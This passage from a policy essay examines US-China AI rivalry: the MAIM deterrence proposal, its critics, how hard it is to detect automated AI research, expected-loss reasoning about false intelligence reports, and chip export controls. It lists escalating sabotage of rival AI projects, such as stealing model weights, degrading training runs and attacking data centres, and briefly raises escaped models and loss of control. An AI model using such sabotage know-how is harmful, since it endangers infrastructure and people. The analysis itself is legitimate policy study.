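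American policy could strengthen that suspicion. IFP wants talks with China but also tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and could have well over a hundred times as much. In the best case, stronger controls, better protection against theft and limits on copying American models' outputs might extend the lead from eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken, but it would also give Beijing less reason to sign a limit that could make its disadvantage permanent.

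IFP's proposals for the dialogue itself are modest. The two sides would write common guidelines for managing automated research and discuss which verification methods each would accept. Companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so a shared text is possible. The incident channel needs more work. Public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

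An escaped model would be the kind of incident the channel is meant for, but a steady doubling in the pace of research might not count as an incident. The two governments could agree to report such a speedup too, but the report, like a declared emergency, could lead the other side to race harder or consider sabotage. They would be wiser to agree in advance on what each will do after a report.

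## Using the signal to justify coercive action

A government that expects a rival to refuse or break an agreement may try to stop the rival's research by threats or force. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper argues that states will sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage should deter everyone from trying. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

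The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. But under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

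### Why automated research is the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy instead of assisting people. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

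A rival would have reason to fear a recursion whether or not the state running it kept control. Losing control would endanger every country, and a state that kept control might develop weapons that made other countries' nuclear forces useless. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the United States would still be waiting to deploy the last of twelve new missile submarines, whose safety depends on being hard to find.

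Automated research is a natural red line because it comes before any such weapon and could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It also leaves most ordinary uses of AI alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five stages of escalation:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly steal model weights, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, or delete code.
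4. Attack the same sites physically.
5. Widen the conflict to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It recommends that states keep any conflict limited by discussing the stages of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and leaving them unfortified. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

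Some of the sharpest criticism of MAIM comes from people who accept the use of force in principle. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI, but it finds that MAIM fails several of the standard conditions for deterrence.

### What a rival can see

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms leave few outside traces. A company can double the pace of its research by improving its software without using more power or buying more chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations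 said the model had surprised them.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In another AI Frontiers example, Washington sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a planned national cloud computing service.

Even with access inside Anthropic, METR could narrow its estimate of the acceleration only to a range of 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence, and its reports could be wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case did not involve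 automated research, but it shows that a false report can lead a military to prepare to use force.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. American companies are probably easier targets than Chinese ones, which AI Frontiers considers much harder to infiltrate. States will also try to hide their capabilities. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written largely at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect other countries to keep any strategically important breakthrough secret. IFP wants American agencies to mislead industrial spies as well as track them. If that worked, Beijing would also find it harder to tell whether an American company had started a recursion.

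Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect them.

### A line that research crosses gradually

"Fully autonomous" is a less precise threshold than it sounds. A company could let AI make 90 percent of its research decisions, then 95, then 99, without any single step that justified an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. It could also keep one person to approve every experiment and insist that its research was not autonomous. Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration happened while people were still directing the research, so a rival that watched only for full autonomy would have had no reason to react.

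MIRI also thinks the line comes too late, because an AI system that can run a recursion is already very close to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. That holds for a takeoff of three years, but if the takeoff lasts only a few months, confirming the signal could by itself use up most of the time.

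Hendrycks and Khoja's other reply is that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the US power grid to test exactly where that limit is. They also point out that laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a foreign government might have to judge a gradual change inside a secret laboratory, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout and a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable. Ambiguity should work better against an obvious crash programme than against an acceleration that builds up over two years.

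MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would make violations easier to detect and prevent, but MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Threats, damage and retaliation

States have considered this kind of attack before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

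In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat today. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to disable only the few data centres running the research, but it would have to know which ones they were.

Sabotage may also do little lasting damage. Stuxnet, the malware that secretly attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can restore the last good version of a model. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both carried on at a slower pace. These games are limited evidence because their designers decide how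 well sabotage works.

Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its project. RAND's critics of MAIM, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 20, and sabotage works 70 percent of the time. Trying is then worth 30 − 20 = 10 on average, and giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to work more than 80 percent of the time to make trying worse than giving up, unless the attacker also threatened to destroy something else.

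Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state from racing. The threat might push the state towards less risky methods, and protecting its project would slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

The attacker must also be able to bear the response. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

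*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth at least 122 to justify a strike when π is 90 percent, and at least 1,020 when π is 50 percent. In the paper's model of the AI race, by contrast, a country can't make a global catastrophe less likely by holding back, so even an enormous expected disaster doesn't discourage it from going ahead.

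MAIM is meant to supply the missing brake. But sabotaging a data centre leaves the victim's missiles untouched, so the attacker has to rely on the victim not to retaliate. The covert stages carry the least risk of retaliation, but better computer security could make them impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

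Covert sabotage also creates a risk of false accusations. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. But training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers could disguise sabotage as one of these failures. A company whose most important run collapsed because of a bug might blame a rival that had done nothing.

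Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough odds on the whole argument, for the case in which the United States leads:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

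Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but anyone who thinks MAIM would keep the peace has to explain why the United States would be much more than 60 percent likely to back down after an effective attack.

### A 30 percent chance of a false reading

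In a simple example, a state receives intelligence that a rival has begun a recursion, and it must choose between sabotage and waiting. The invented numbers below are losses, so lower is better.

| Choice | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 70 | 90 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Sabotage is risky even when the report is true, because it may fail and the rival may retaliate. Acting on a false report is worse, because the attack prevents nothing and gives the rival a reason to start a secret programme.

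If the report is certainly true, sabotage is better, with a loss of 70 compared with 100 from waiting. If there is a 30 percent chance that the report is false, the expected loss is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76 from sabotage and 0.7 × 100 = 70 from waiting. The state should then wait, even though the report is more likely true than false. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance that the report is false passes 25 percent.

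The state would do better still if it could check in time whether the report was true and attack only if it was. Its expected loss would then fall to 0.7 × 70 = 49. A perfect check would therefore be worth up to 21 units, which is a strong argument for spending on intelligence and inspections before cyberweapons. The check would be worth much less if it came too late for sabotage to work.

Fear of the other side can reverse the choice again. Suppose that waiting carries a 20 percent chance that the rival, expecting sabotage, strikes first and causes a further loss of 40. The expected loss from waiting rises from 70 to 78, and sabotage looks better, although the evidence about the rival's research hasn't changed. AI Frontiers describes this spiral, in which each side feels pressure to attack because it expects the other to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum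 and Dung, 2026) adds that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

### Announcing an acceleration

Chinese officials could read Anthropic's November statement to investors and METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration. Neither described a recursion, but a foreign official who heard only that a leading American company had crossed its own threshold for automated research might think the company had also crossed the red line for sabotage.

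If rivals treat a company's early-warning threshold as grounds for an attack, companies and governments will have a reason to set it higher, measure less or keep the result secret. Rivals would then have worse information and misread it more often. A country that is more open than its rival also faces more danger. American companies publish far more about their automated research than Chinese ones do, so Beijing has more evidence to act on and Washington is more likely to act on a mistaken reading.

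Announcing a red line for the other side has drawbacks too. If Washington declared that it would sabotage any Chinese laboratory whose progress became four times as fast, Beijing would learn that a 3.9-fold speedup was safe and would have a reason to hide its measurements. If Chinese progress then reached fourfold and Washington did nothing, its next threat would be less believable.

A state can reduce the risk from its own announcements by including what has not changed, for example that people still choose the experiments and can stop the agents. It could also brief its rival privately before announcing anything publicly.

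Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, Mazarr also proposes that the United States disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure so that a first strike couldn't succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, likewise relies on resilience without trying to win the race or slow it down.

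This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might oppose the strongest computer security, because rivals that can spy on a laboratory and attack it with software have less need for missiles. But weak security would also let those rivals steal the models. A government can't fully pursue both strategies, and tighter security has the advantage of being useful even if nobody plans an attack.

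### Tighter controls on chips and equipment

A milder way to put pressure on a rival is to restrict its access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments can lift export controls after a false alarm, and controls are much less likely than sabotage to start a war. IFP wants the United States to tighten both kinds of control and track where American chips go after their first sale.

Controls act slowly because they leave the rival with the chips it already has. Suppose its stock of chips would otherwise double every year. A ban on chip sales takes six months to have any effect, because officials have to write the rules and the rival has chips on order. Controls on equipment take two years, after which the rival's factories keep producing at the same rate but can't expand. The table shows the rival's stock at the end of takeoff as a share of what it would have been without controls.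 In the first two rows, the rival imports all its chips, and in the last, it makes them itself.

| Measure, starting when takeoff begins | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on chip sales | 71% | 18% |
| Ban that half of the chips evade | 85% | 59% |
| Equipment controls | 100% | 85% |

Even the complete ban would do little in a one-year takeoff. Because the shortage would build up gradually, the rival could still do about 90 percent as much computing over the year as it would have without the ban, compared with 41 percent over three years. If the ban had begun a year before takeoff, the rival would end a one-year takeoff with only 35 percent as many chips, so controls work much better when they start before takeoff than when they are a response to it.

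Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But a software-driven takeoff can run on existing chips, and a rival can also rent computing power abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a measure that could work faster, though they intend it mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. A firmware update could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and shut down key functions if it had crossed a border without permission. The update could reach chips already in use if their owners couldn't block it.

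How a rival interprets the controls also depends on whose research is accelerating. Tighter American controls would be a fairly restrained response to a speedup in Chinese research. But if Washington tightened controls while American research sped up, China would see the United States pulling ahead and cutting off China's means of catching up. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but this combination could push it to race. Beijing could also see it as a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer with sabotage.
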